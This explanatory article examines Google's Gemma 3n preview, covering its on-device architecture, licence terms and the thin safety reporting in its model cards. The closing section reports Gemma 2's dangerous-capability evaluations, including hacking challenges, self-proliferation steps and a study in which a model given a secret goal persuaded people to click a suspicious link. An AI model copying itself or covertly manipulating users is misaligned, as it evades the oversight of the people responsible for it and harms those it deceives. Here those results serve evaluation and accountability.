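# Google's Gemma 3n Preview of May 2025 and Its Safety Documentation

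## What Google previewed in May 2025

Gemma 3n is a small generative AI model that Google designed to run on phones, tablets and laptops. Google previewed it on 20 May 2025 at I/O, its annual developer conference, and released it in full on 26 June. The full model takes in text, images, video and audio and produces text. It belongs to the Gemma family, which Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, builds from the same research and technology as its flagship Gemini models. People use Gemini through Google's products and services. Gemma models are open-weight, meaning that anyone who accepts the licence can download the weights, or parameters (the numbers set during training), run them on their own hardware and modify them.

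Google released the first Gemma in early 2024. *Google announces its answer to DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) called this a noteworthy shift away from a proprietary-only approach. Gemma 3 followed in March 2025, two months before the 3n preview. Google has also built specialised Gemma models, such as CodeGemma for programming and ShieldGemma for screening content. Most of them have a model card, the developer's document on a model's data, tests, intended uses and limits. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of these documents, lists fifteen for the Gemma family. The card matters more than usual for Gemma 3n because the announcement covered safety in only one three-sentence paragraph.

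### Why open weights on a phone are hard to police

When a company hosts a model, the weights stay on its servers, so the company can inspect requests, add safety filters (separate software that blocks harmful inputs or outputs), and replace a faulty version for everyone at once. Google's hosted services include safety features of this kind, according to an older version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, the contract for developers who use those services.

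If Google removed Gemma 3n from every site that distributes it, the copies of the weights already on people's devices would still work. Google could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it.

Filters have the same problem. Google's *Gemma 3n model card* encourages developers to add safeguards suited to their own products, and a developer can build a filter into an app. But a person who holds the weights can run them outside the app, without the filter. An offline phone also cannot reach a filter on a server. The remaining safeguard is the behaviour Google trained into the model, but the licence lets users retrain the model too.

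Offline use was a selling point of Gemma 3n. *On-device small language models with multimodality, RAG, and Function Calling* (Sherwood, Chan et al., 2025), published on the day of the preview, gives the example of field technicians with no phone service who photograph a part and ask the model about it. Local processing also keeps the photograph on the device, which is good for privacy but means that Google doesn't see what people ask.

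### The announcement

Earlier Gemma 3 models ran on a single cloud or desktop accelerator, the specialised chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. In *Announcing Gemma 3n preview*, Lucas Gonzalez and Rakesh Shivanna of Google DeepMind (2025) presented Gemma 3n as an extension of that work to everyday devices. Google had developed the new model's architecture with the mobile hardware makers Qualcomm Technologies, MediaTek and Samsung's System LSI business. Gonzalez and Shivanna claimed that Gemma 3n starts responding about 1.5 times faster on mobile devices than Gemma 3 4B, the earlier model closest to it in size, and with better quality.

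The preview also let developers try, months ahead, the architecture planned for the next generation of Gemini Nano, the model that Google builds into Android and Chrome. In August, *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025) announced the new Nano with the Pixel 10 phones, and in October Google (2025) confirmed that this version, nano-v3, has the same architecture as Gemma 3n. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) later described Gemma 4, released in April 2026, as the foundation for Gemini Nano 4. Sharing an architecture does not make Gemma 3n and Nano the same model, and Google's safety claims for Gemma 3n do not automatically apply to Nano.

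### Fitting the model into a phone's memory

Gemma 3n comes in two sizes, E2B and E4B. The E stands for "effective". E2B has about 5 billion parameters and E4B about 8 billion, but Gonzalez and Shivanna wrote that the models need only as much memory as ones with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, and can run in 2 GB and 3 GB of memory, respectively.

Most of the saving comes from Per-Layer Embeddings, or PLE. Like other transformer language models, Gemma 3n breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An ordinary transformer looks up one embedding, a list of numbers, for each token before the first layer. Gemma 3n has additional embeddings for each layer, which improve its output and make up a large share of its parameters.

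These extra parameters do not have to sit in the fast, scarce memory of the accelerator. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* divides the parameters into four groups (text, visual, audio and PLE), and the procedure treats them differently:

1. The device keeps the PLE parameters outside the model's operating memory, in fast local storage.
2. The phone's general-purpose processor, the CPU, does the PLE computation, as Sanseviero and Ballantyne (2025), in *Introducing Gemma 3n*, explained at the full release. The accelerator holds only the core transformer weights.
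3. As each layer runs, the software feeds in the PLE data for that layer.
4. If a task involves no pictures or sound, the software does not load the visual and audio parameters either.

Google says these steps reduce the parameters E2B loads from more than 5 billion in standard execution to 1.91 billion. The lower figure depends on both PLE and the fourth step, so an app that uses images or speech will need to load more.

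At the common precision of 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, 1.91 billion parameters would take up about 3.8 GB. Fitting them in 2 GB therefore requires quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Sherwood and colleagues estimated that 4-bit storage shrinks language models by a factor of 2.5 to 4 compared with 16-bit storage.

Google's own phone test gives a less flattering picture of the total. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3n model card* for the preview weights includes measurements from a Samsung S25 Ultra with weights at 4-bit precision:

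| | Run on the CPU | Run on the graphics chip (GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model file | 4.2 GB | 4.2 GB |
| Peak main memory of the process | 3.9 GB | 5.5 GB |
| GPU memory | 0.2 GB | 3.0 GB |
| Output speed, tokens per second | 12.8 | 16.1 |

The introduction to that page labels the weights E2B, but the repository is named E4B. The file size shows that E4B is correct, because 8 billion parameters at half a byte each take up 4 GB, whereas E2B would need about 2.5 GB. The advertised 3 GB matches the GPU memory in one of the two runs but understates the total memory the phone needs. Google DeepMind said the numbers would improve during the preview.

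### One model inside another

The second technique, MatFormer, is named after matryoshka dolls. Researchers at Google DeepMind and three American universities introduced it in *MatFormer* (2023) as a way to train one model and get several sizes from it. Otherwise, developers have to train each size separately, and a user whose device falls between two sizes has to settle for the smaller.

The nesting happens in the feed-forward block, the part of each transformer layer that holds most of its parameters. The block has a row of $d_{\mathrm{ff}}$ hidden units, or neurons. MatFormer defines a series of widths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_g = d_{\mathrm{ff}}$, and the submodel of size $i$ uses only the first $m_i$ neurons. For an input $x$ it computes

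$$\mathrm{FFN}_i(x) = \sigma\left(x \cdot W_1[0{:}m_i]^{\top}\right) \cdot W_2[0{:}m_i],$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the block's two weight matrices, the brackets select their first $m_i$ rows, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. Every smaller block is literally a slice of the larger one.

A slice of an ordinary trained model would perform badly because it was never trained to work alone. MatFormer addresses this by picking one of the widths at random at each training step, then running and optimising only the submodel of that width. In most of their experiments, the researchers used four widths (an eighth, a quarter, a half and the whole of the block) with equal probability. The first eighth of the neurons therefore takes part in every step and the last half in only one step out of four, so the early neurons learn to do the essential work and the later ones learn to improve on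 it.

The researchers tested this on language models of up to 850 million parameters. They extracted submodels of 582 million parameters or more from the largest model, and these beat separately trained models of the same sizes on validation loss (prediction error on text held back from training) and on downstream tasks. The experiments support the method but don't show how well it works in Gemma 3n, which is roughly nine times as large as the largest model tested. Gonzalez and Shivanna left further detail to a forthcoming technical report.

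Gemma 3n's E4B model contains all the parameters of E2B, and Google trained the two together. Developers can also assemble models of intermediate size by varying the width of the feed-forward block between 8,192 and 16,384 neurons per layer. Gonzalez and Shivanna also promised that a device would be able to trade quality against speed "on the fly", without storing two models. At the full release, Sanseviero and Ballantyne still described this switching as a future capability.

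### What people could use, and when

On 20 May, developers could try Gemma 3n in two ways. Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models, offered it in the browser with text input only. Google AI Edge, a set of tools for running models on devices, supported text and image input, and developers could download the weights for it from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. They first had to log in and accept Google's licence, but Hugging Face processed these requests immediately, so this step showed developers the terms without screening who could download the weights. The weights were instruction-tuned, meaning they had been further trained to follow instructions and safety policies.

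The downloadable version handled only text and vision, according to the preview card. The announcement also listed speech transcription and translation among the model's abilities, but said a public implementation of these audio features was "coming soon".

The two routes also came under different contracts. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on the day of the preview, cover AI Studio and require users to be at least 18. The licence for the weights requires only that users be legally able to enter into a contract.

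Google last updated the model card on its developer site on 17 June, nine days before the full release. That version already lists pre-trained weights, from before instruction tuning, which the preview had not included. The release on 26 June added these weights and audio input. The model could also now be used outside Google's own tools. Hugging Face's *Gemma 3n fully available in the open-source ecosystem!* (2025) announced support the same day in widely used open-source software such as Transformers, llama.cpp and Ollama.

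### The licence and the Prohibited Use Policy

Because Google cannot supervise the weights after download, it attaches conditions to them by contract. The contract in force at the preview was the *Gemma Terms of Use* (2025), dated 24 March. It permits people to use, modify and redistribute Gemma, including commercially, and it binds anyone who uses the model, wherever they got it. Those who pass on copies must include the agreement, mark any files they have changed, and write Google's use restrictions into their own terms as an enforceable provision. The same duties apply to "Model Derivatives", which cover fine-tuned versions and new models trained on Gemma's outputs to imitate it. Google claims no rights in the outputs and makes users solely responsible for them.

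The restrictions are in a separate document, Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which dates from the launch of the first Gemma. It bans, among other things:

- child sexual abuse material, violent extremist content and help with crime
- spam, phishing and malware
- harassment, incitement to violence and encouragement of self-harm
- tracking people without their consent
- impersonation without disclosure, and passing off generated content as human work
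- automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being, for instance in hiring, housing or insurance
- sexually explicit content, unless it serves scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes

The policy does not name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The closest item is a ban on instructions for synthesising illegal substances, and the general ban on facilitating crime would presumably cover the rest. Another clause forbids attempts to circumvent safety filters or deliberately make the model break the policy. Read literally, it bans what outside safety researchers do when they test a model, with no exception for them. But the clause appears in a list of "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities", which suggests a narrower target.

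Google may restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes violates the terms. It may also terminate the agreement with a user in breach, who must then delete every copy of the model. Both remedies depend on Google learning of the violation. Restricting use also requires a technical channel to the device, which an offline phone lacks, and termination relies on the person who broke the rules to delete the file. The terms may deter companies with a product and a reputation to protect, but a private individual who misuses the model at home faces little risk of enforcement.

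Google's current *Gemma Terms of Use*, dated 1 April 2026, still applies the same clauses to Gemma 3n. Gemma 4 has a separate licence, apparently Apache 2.0, which is a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses.

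## The safety claims and the testing behind them

Once Gemma 3n is on someone's phone, its main safeguard is the behaviour Google trained into it. The public evidence on that behaviour comes from one paragraph of the announcement and a few sections of the preview card, which Google published with the May weights.

### The paragraph in the announcement

Under the heading "Building Responsibly, Together", Gonzalez and Shivanna stated Google's commitment to responsible development. They wrote that Gemma 3n, "like all Gemma models", had undergone "rigorous safety evaluations", "data governance" and fine-tuning to match Google's safety policies. They added that the company approaches open models "with careful risk assessment" and keeps refining its practices.

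The paragraph makes four claims. "Safety evaluations" means that Google tested the model for harmful behaviour, though the paragraph doesn't specify which harms or give the results. "Data governance" means control over the training data, which could range from deleting illegal images to recording where text came from. The fine-tuning claim is that Google trained the model further to follow its content rules. "Risk assessment" implies that someone weighed the harm the release might do, but Gonzalez and Shivanna did not report the reasoning or the conclusion.

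The paragraph contains no method, result or number, although the rest of the post gives many numbers, including a score of 50.1% on a translation benchmark. It also does not mention the model card. Developers who went to Hugging Face for the weights would find the card on the same page, but people who read only the announcement would not know it existed.

The card gives some detail on testing and data but almost none on safety fine-tuning. The closest account is in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), published two months earlier. Google trained Gemma 3 with supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The words "like all Gemma models" suggest that Gemma 3n was trained similarly.

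According to the same report, releasing an open model calls for rigorous risk assessment because nobody can recall published weights. But Google expected Gemma 3 to have a "negligible effect on the overall risk landscape", since larger and more powerful open models were already available. Google also assumes that thorough tests of a more capable model often give enough assurance about less capable ones. This is plausible for knowledge, since a small model is unlikely to contain more dangerous chemistry than a large one, but weaker for behaviour, because a small model may be more likely to write abuse. Google's practice with Gemini reflects this difference. According to *Gemini* (2023), the company tested only certain versions for dangerous capabilities but checked every version used in its products against its safety policies.

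### What Google filtered out of the training data

Gemma 3n was trained on about 11 trillion tokens of data in more than 140 languages. Google DeepMind says it filtered the data in three ways. It searched for child sexual abuse material at multiple stages of data preparation, used automated tools to remove "certain personal information and other sensitive data", and filtered for quality and safety "in line with our policies". In the version of the model card on Google's developer site, the words "our policies" link to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), which describes in general terms how the company governs AI but does not list what the filters remove.

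Data filtering matters more for an open model than for a hosted one. Someone who retrains Gemma 3n can make it refuse less often, but to restore material filtered out of its training data, they would have to find that material and add it themselves.

Still, it is hard to tell how well the filters worked, because Google DeepMind gives no figures for how much they removed or how often they missed something. They were also meant to remove only "certain" personal information. One way to check is to test for memorisation, for instance by giving the model the start of a passage from its training data and seeing whether it completes the rest word for word. In the progress report, Google lists automated memorisation tests among its evaluations of Gemma models, but the Gemma 3n card doesn't mention any.

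### How Google tested the model

Google DeepMind used "structured evaluations" and internal red-teaming to test whether the model breaks Google's content policies. Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety*, a guide for outside developers, explains how these methods differ. In a structured evaluation, testers run the model on a prepared set of adversarial queries, each aimed at a particular policy. Some queries ask directly for forbidden content, such as bomb instructions. Others disguise the request with misspellings, politeness or a cover story, such as being a cave explorer who needs an explosive for an excavation.

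Red-teaming is less structured. Specialists attack the model and pursue whatever seems to work. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's human raters changed their approach during a conversation in response to Gemini's replies. That can expose failures that a fixed list of prompts would miss. Several teams red-teamed Gemma 3n, each with its own goals and measures, but the card omits how many people took part, how long they spent and what they found.

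The tests covered three categories:

- child safety, including sexual abuse and exploitation
- content safety, including harassment, violence and gore, and hate speech
- representational harms, meaning bias, stereotyping, and harmful associations or inaccuracies

Google tested each category with text prompts and prompts with images. Weidinger and colleagues give an example of an image test for representational harms, in which testers show the model a photograph of a person and ask what level of education that person has. A photograph usually doesn't show this, so a model that answers may be relying on a stereotype.

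The word "including" makes it unclear what else these categories cover. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* has a fuller list of what Google's safety policies forbid, which also names sexually explicit content, encouragement of self-harm, instructions for harmful activities, disclosure of sensitive personal information and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The content safety tests for Gemma 3n may well have covered all of these, but the card does not name them. It also does not mention any tests of hacking ability or of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

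Google's guide also recommends external evaluations, in which independent experts design their own tests. Weidinger and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Google DeepMind, argued that outsiders can verify a developer's results and find gaps in its tests. They also reported that outside organisations had tested Gemini Ultra before its release. Google appears to have done all the testing described in the Gemma 3n card itself.

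### Why the testers keep their prompts secret

Google's developers test a model repeatedly while building it. A group outside the development team conducts assurance evaluations, which the company relies on for release decisions. For Gemma 3n, this group kept its prompts from the developers and gave them only high-level findings.

Weidinger and colleagues say this arrangement addresses two problems. The first is contamination, where test prompts end up in the training data and a model can do well because it has already seen them. The second is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

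Suppose the developers could see which 30 of 1,000 test prompts drew harmful answers from the model. They could add a refusal for each one to the training data. The next test would show almost no violations, but a user who worded the same request differently might still get the harmful answer. If the developers know only that the model is weak on, say, harassment, they have to improve its behaviour on harassment in general. The hidden prompts then give a fairer estimate of how the model will respond to requests Google has not anticipated.

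A hidden set of prompts can still be too easy, out of date or missing a whole type of harm, and the developers cannot tell. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial prompts need regular review and revision. The testers are also independent of the development team but not of Google, which employs both groups.

Google DeepMind reports "notable" assurance results to its Responsibility and Safety Council as part of the release review. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the council as an internal review group co-chaired by the laboratory's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice president for responsibility, Helen King. The model card does not explain what makes a result notable, what result would have stopped the release or what the council concluded about Gemma 3n.

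The independence of Google's internal reviewers became an issue again in 2026. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported internal concerns that moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people closer to the company's lobbying operation could make the team less independent.

### What "minimal policy violations" could mean

The results take up four sentences. Google DeepMind claims "safe levels of performance" in all three categories "relative to previous Gemma models". It also says that both sizes of the model produced "minimal policy violations" with text, image and audio input. The three categories do not mention audio. Google DeepMind says the model improved significantly on earlier Gemma models in "high severity violations". It ran all the tests without safety filters, and mainly in English.

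Google almost certainly has numbers behind these words. The Gemma 3 report describes how the company measures violations in assurance evaluations: testers put a large number of synthetic adversarial queries to the model, and human raters label each answer as violating policy or not. If $k$ of $n$ answers break the rules, the violation rate is

$$v = \frac{k}{n}.$$

The report then calls Gemma 3's rate "significantly low" without printing it. The Gemma 3n card does not give one either, and a claim of improvement cannot take its place. The figures in this table are invented:

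| Invented example | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate of the earlier model | 4% | 0.4% |
| Violation rate of the new model | 2% | 0.2% |
| Reduction | half | half |
| Violations by the new model per 100,000 hostile requests | 2,000 | 200 |

In both cases, Google could truthfully report that it had halved the rate, and some people would call either result minimal. But the new model in case A breaks the rules ten times as often as the one in case B. A developer might release an app without a filter in case B but think it reckless to do so in case A.

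The number of prompts also matters. With 1,000 prompts per model, the drop from 40 violations to 20 in case A is unlikely to be luck, but the drop from 4 to 2 in case B could easily be chance. Without $k$ and $n$, readers cannot tell whether Google DeepMind meant "significant" in the statistical or the everyday sense.

Google DeepMind claims significant improvement over earlier models only for high-severity violations, so the number of milder ones might have stayed the same or even risen. It does not define severity or say which earlier models it used, which matters because the first Gemma is easier to beat than Gemma 3. The comparison is also valid only if the old and new models were given the same test. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which also reports safety relative to older models, warns that Google had updated some of its automated tests and that the new results were not comparable with those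 in earlier reports.

A model can also achieve a low violation rate by being less useful, since one that refuses every request never breaks a content rule. The Gemini 2.5 report therefore compares helpfulness as well as safety. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) repeats the phrase "minimal policy violations" but adds that unjustified refusals stayed low. The Gemma 3n card has no such statement.

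Google DeepMind names the use of mainly English prompts as a limitation. It is a considerable one for a model whose announcement promoted better performance in Japanese, German, Korean, Spanish and French. Translating the prompts would only partly solve the problem because, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, many harms take different forms in different cultures. The results are therefore weak evidence of safety for someone building an app in Korean.

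### For and against this way of reporting

Google has good reasons to withhold some of this information. If it published its assurance prompts, they could end up in its own or another company's training data, and later test results would be less meaningful. Public benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Google's guide notes that very capable models have scored close to 99% on some of them, which leaves little room to measure progress.

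Testing without filters was also the right choice for open weights, because many users will run the model without them. The tested model may still differ from the one they run, since they can retrain it or store it at lower precision. The card's capability benchmarks used 32-bit numbers and its phone measurements used 4-bit weights, but Google DeepMind does not specify which precision the safety tests used.

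Nobody outside Google can check the results of its safety tests. Anyone can download Gemma 3n and test it with their own prompts, but they cannot repeat Google's tests, see how hard Google's prompts were or find out what the raters counted as a violation. Weidinger and colleagues themselves wrote that developers should publish their evaluation methods and practices so that the scientific community can scrutinize them.

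A developer can publish the rates from a safety test while keeping the prompts secret. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses hidden prompts and publishes grades. Google is a founding member of MLCommons, and its progress report cites a Gemma model's strong result on the benchmark. Google researchers also proposed the model card format in 2019, with fields for quantitative analyses and decision thresholds. *Gemma 2* (2024) reported numerical scores on public safety benchmarks.

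Google could have published the failure rates for Gemma 3n and one earlier model on the same hidden prompts, which would have shown the size of the improvement without revealing any of the prompts. Rates are misleading for comparing companies that use different prompts, because they depend on how hard the prompts are. A company that reports 2% on a difficult set may have a safer model than one that reports 1% on an easy set.

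Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro drew a similar complaint. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card's safety information "meager".

### What Google leaves to developers

The card ends with four risks and some ways to reduce them. Much of the work falls to the people who build products with the model:

| Risk | What Google provides or reports doing | What it asks of developers |
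|---|---|---|
| Biased output | Data preparation and tests for representational harms | Monitor the model continuously and explore ways to reduce bias |
| Harmful content | Guidelines for responsible use | Take care and add safeguards that suit the product |
| Deliberate misuse | The Prohibited Use Policy, educational material and a way to report misuse | Learn about the risks and help educate users |
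| Privacy violations | Removal of certain personal data from the training set | Follow privacy regulations and use techniques that protect privacy |

Google encourages most of the measures in the right-hand column but does not require them. It says it protects its own products more fully by filtering outputs, giving the model standing instructions on how to behave, releasing new features to small groups first, and monitoring user feedback so that it can fix problems quickly. The makers of a phone app can copy some of this, but running the model on a phone makes filtering and monitoring harder. ShieldGemma 2, an image filter that Google offers developers, has 4 billion parameters, which would take up about 2 GB even at 4-bit precision, on top of the memory that Gemma 3n needs. Continuous monitoring would require developers to collect what people type, say or photograph, which would undo the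 privacy of running the model locally.

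## What changed between the preview and the full release

The full release of 26 June 2025 added audio and video input and the pre-trained weights, but the safety text in the release card is identical to that in the preview card.

### The two cards compared

The table compares Google DeepMind's preview card with the card Google posted on Hugging Face for the full release of the instruction-tuned E4B model.

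| Part of the card | Preview | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory note | Preview version, for use with Google AI Edge | Launch version, for use with the Transformers library |
| Inputs the download accepts | Text and vision | Text, images, video and audio |
| Open weights described | Instruction-tuned | Pre-trained and instruction-tuned |
| Usage code | None | Examples in Python |
| Phone speed figures | Samsung S25 Ultra | None |
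| Benchmark scores | 29 benchmarks, two model sizes | The same |
| Ethics and safety text | Three test categories and a paragraph of results | The same |

Most of the differences come from the type of file each page offers. The preview page offered a file for phones, so it gave phone speeds, while the release page offers weights for Transformers and shows how to load them. Google moved the phone figures to separate pages for its phone software. On one of these, Google DeepMind reports that E4B generates 9.2 tokens per second on the CPU of a Samsung S24 Ultra and 9.4 on its GPU. Both figures are lower than the preview's, but the phone is a generation older than the one used for the preview, so they don't show that the model became slower.

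Google also made small edits to the model card, dropping two sentences about where Gemma models are useful and fixing an awkward phrase about speech translation in the list of intended uses. Someone apparently went through the card before the release and left the safety section unchanged.

Google DeepMind had written that section by 31 May, the date of a stored copy of the preview page, so the text is at least 26 days older than the full release.

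One possible innocent explanation is that Google tested the complete model before the preview and then released it in stages, so it had nothing to update. The preview card supports this, because Google had already run 11 of the 29 benchmarks on pre-trained models, which nobody outside the company could download yet, and it already claimed safety results for audio. Alternatively, Google may have run more safety tests in June and not published them, or it may never have tested the final files. The cards don't include test dates, so readers can't tell which happened.

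The same caution applies to everything the cards leave out. If a card does not mention a test, outsiders cannot tell from the card whether Google ran it.

### A release guide without a safety passage

The May announcement had at least a paragraph on safety. The developer guide that Sanseviero and Ballantyne published on 26 June is longer and more technical but has no safety passage.

The guide does include a new quality result: E4B scored over 1300 on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. Sanseviero and Ballantyne wrote that no other model with fewer than 10 billion parameters had reached that score. LMArena measures preference rather than safety, and some voters may well prefer a model that answers a risky question to one that declines.

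In its guide for programmers, Google encourages developers to fine-tune the model and offers $150,000 in prizes for products that use its offline, image and audio abilities. Developers who started with the guide would have had to find the model card on their own to learn what Google had tested. Google may have seen no need to repeat that information in the guide.

### Audio

In both model cards, Google DeepMind claims "minimal policy violations" for audio input. But it describes all three test categories as using text prompts and image prompts, and the preview weights could not take audio.

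Google described the model's speech recognition in May, so it had a version with working audio before the public did, and its testers could have used that version. The safety section also seems to describe Gemma 3n as a whole rather than the specific file on the page. Google DeepMind attached the same section, including the audio result, to a preview file of E2B that accepts only text input.

The card doesn't make clear what the audio tests covered. Google may have run all three categories with spoken prompts and forgotten to mention audio in the descriptions. It may have tested audio only in the assurance evaluations, which the card describes separately and without listing any categories. Or it may have run a much smaller set of audio tests.

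Speech reaches the model by a different route from writing. An audio encoder turns every 160 milliseconds of sound into one token, so a 30-second clip, the longest the release accepted, becomes about 188 tokens. The language model takes in these tokens directly, without a written transcript. If Google used mainly written examples to teach the model to refuse, it might refuse less reliably when someone speaks the same request. Testers could check this by recording prompts that the model refuses in writing and playing them to it.

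Some problems with audio have no written equivalent. A user could ask the model to guess a speaker's ethnicity or health from their voice, much as they could ask it to guess someone's education from a photograph. Transcription also makes it harder to define a policy violation. An accurate transcript of a hateful speech contains hate speech, and raters need a rule for whether that counts against the model. Google DeepMind does not give such a rule in the card.

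Language is another weak point. Sanseviero and Ballantyne reported particularly strong speech translation between English and Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, but Google wrote its safety prompts mainly in English. The release card has no score for any audio task, as all 29 benchmarks use text. A year later, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* compared the new models with Gemma 3n on translating speech into English, using BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. Gemma 3n E4B scored 41.8 for Spanish, 22.3 for Japanese and 17.4 for Chinese. A model that understands Chinese speech much less well than Spanish might miss a harmful request in Chinese or misread a harmless one, and tests in English would not reveal either problem.

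Video gets even less attention. The release card lists it as an input, but Google DeepMind doesn't mention it in the test categories or the results. The image tests are probably some evidence about video safety, because a video is a series of images. But they would miss cases where each frame is harmless and the sequence is not.

### The pre-trained weights

A pre-trained model has learned only to continue its input. In the example on Google's card for the pre-trained E2B weights, the input is a photograph of a bee on a flower and the words "in this image, there is", which the model completes. In the example for the instruction-tuned model, the prompt is a question about a picture, which the model answers.

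This difference affects safety because Google trains a model to follow its content rules after pre-training. Someone who wants a threatening letter has to get past the instruction-tuned model's refusals, but they can write the first few lines and have the pre-trained model continue. The announcement's claim about fine-tuning to match Google's safety policies therefore cannot apply to the pre-trained weights. Data filtering is the only safeguard in the model card that clearly applies to them. Google DeepMind describes removing personal information as part of making "pre-trained models safe and reliable".

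It is unclear from the release card whether the safety results cover the pre-trained weights. Google DeepMind labels every column in the benchmark tables PT (pre-trained) or IT (instruction-tuned), but it does not label the safety results this way. It says they hold "across all model sizes", which presumably means E2B and E4B. Google probably tested the instruction-tuned models, because it makes little sense to test whether a model refuses hostile requests if it has never learned to respond to requests. If so, the release card contains no safety test results for the pre-trained weights.

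There are still good reasons to publish pre-trained weights. Researchers can use them to study what a model learns before safety training, and developers can adapt them to a narrow task without first undoing Google's choices about how a chatbot should talk. Publishing them probably adds only a modest risk of deliberate misuse, because a determined person could already have retrained the instruction-tuned weights to refuse less, and the pre-trained ones mainly save them that work.

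Honest mistakes may be a bigger problem. A developer who fine-tunes the pre-trained model on school exercises to make a homework helper might read about "minimal policy violations" in the card and assume that the result applies to the app, which has had no safety training unless the developer supplied it. The release card gives general advice to add safeguards but has no separate warning for people who build on the pre-trained weights.

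### Sizes and precisions between the tested models

Developers can also make versions of Gemma 3n that Google never packaged. Using a method Google calls Mix-n-Match, they can cut models of intermediate size out of E4B by narrowing individual feed-forward blocks and leaving out whole layers. Even with only two widths to choose from in each layer, a 30-layer model would have $2^{30}$ possible combinations, or more than a billion.

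Google could not have tested every combination, but it did recommend some. With the release it published MatFormer Lab, a tool that shows developers how to extract combinations that did well on benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Google could have run its safety tests on these recommended models too, but neither the guide nor the card mentions such tests.

Custom models between E2B and E4B in size probably behave much like those two, since they consist of the same parts. But Google describes training only the two standard sizes together, and a custom model could refuse less often while keeping its knowledge. MMLU would not reveal this because it contains no requests that a model should refuse. The scores that Sanseviero and Ballantyne published for the in-between sizes also come from pre-trained models, so they don't measure how well safety training holds up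 when the model is made smaller.

Precision raises a similar question, because the card does not specify which one the safety tests used. The sample code in the release card adds a third possibility, 16 bits, to the 4 bits of the preview download and the 32 of the capability benchmarks. Four bits can represent only 16 different values. In the simplest kind of quantization, the software picks a step size $s$ and replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of it:

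$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right).$$

As long as $w$ is within the range of the 16 values, the error is at most $s/2$. Each error is small, but the model has billions of weights and the effects can add up. When the model is about equally likely to refuse or comply, these effects could make either response more likely.

During the five-week preview, the only weights people could download differed from those used for every capability score in the card. Google has continued to update the 4-bit files since then. litert-community's *Multi-Modality Models*, a list of phone-ready models on Hugging Face, shows updates to the E4B files on 25 November 2025 and to the E2B files on 8 December. The E4B files now accept audio, and their card still has the safety text from May.

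Changes made by outside developers take the model further from anything Google tested. Sherwood and colleagues' instructions for customising a model are to fine-tune it, convert it for phones and quantize it, and any of these steps can change how it behaves. The Hugging Face page for the preview E4B weights lists 13 fine-tuned versions. Google can hardly be responsible for those, but it could say which of its own files it tested, in a line such as "E2B and E4B, instruction-tuned, 16-bit", so that developers know how far their version is from the tested one.

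### The promised technical report

A fuller account might have settled some of these questions. In May, Gonzalez and Shivanna promised more on Mix-n-Match in an "upcoming technical report". They did not promise safety results, but the Gemma 3 report covered safety as well as architecture, so a similar report on Gemma 3n might have too.

The developer guide does not repeat the promise. Sanseviero and Ballantyne announced a different report, on MobileNet-V5, the part of Gemma 3n that processes images. Google's suggested citation in the release card leads to a page of its developer documentation.

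The Gemma 4 report, published in July 2026, cites a technical report for Gemma 3 but only a product page for Gemma 3n. That page, Google DeepMind's *Optimized on-device performance*, promotes the model's small memory footprint, offline use and ability to transcribe and translate speech. The citation suggests that Google had not published a full report on Gemma 3n by then, since its researchers would normally cite one, but they may have preferred to cite the page.

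## Comparison with other Gemma models and outside tests

Google published technical reports on Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, so readers can compare the Gemma 3n card with what the company disclosed about those models. The table includes tests of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards. "No results" means Google published none, although it may have run the test.

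| | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Gemma 3n (May and June 2025) | Gemma 4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of content rules | "Significantly lower", no rate | "Significantly low", no rate | "Minimal", no rate | "Minimal", no rate |
| CBRN knowledge | Low, no scores | Low, no scores | No results | No results |
| Hacking | Scores | No results | No results | No results |
| Persuasion and self-copying | Scores | No results | No results | No results |
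| Repeating training data | Rates | Rates | No results | No results |

### From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3

Google tested the largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. The model solved 34 of 76 challenges in a public set, compared with 12 for the older CodeGemma 7B and 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It did badly on harder challenges, solving one of 13 in Google's own set and none of 13 in another.

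The testers also checked for self-proliferation, a model's ability to set up copies of itself on other machines and obtain the resources to keep them running. Gemma 2 completed none of the ten challenges in full, but it completed 22 of 45 intermediate steps. In a persuasion study, the testers gave the model a secret goal, and it persuaded 34% of participants to click a suspicious link. Gemini models had persuaded between 18% and 43%.

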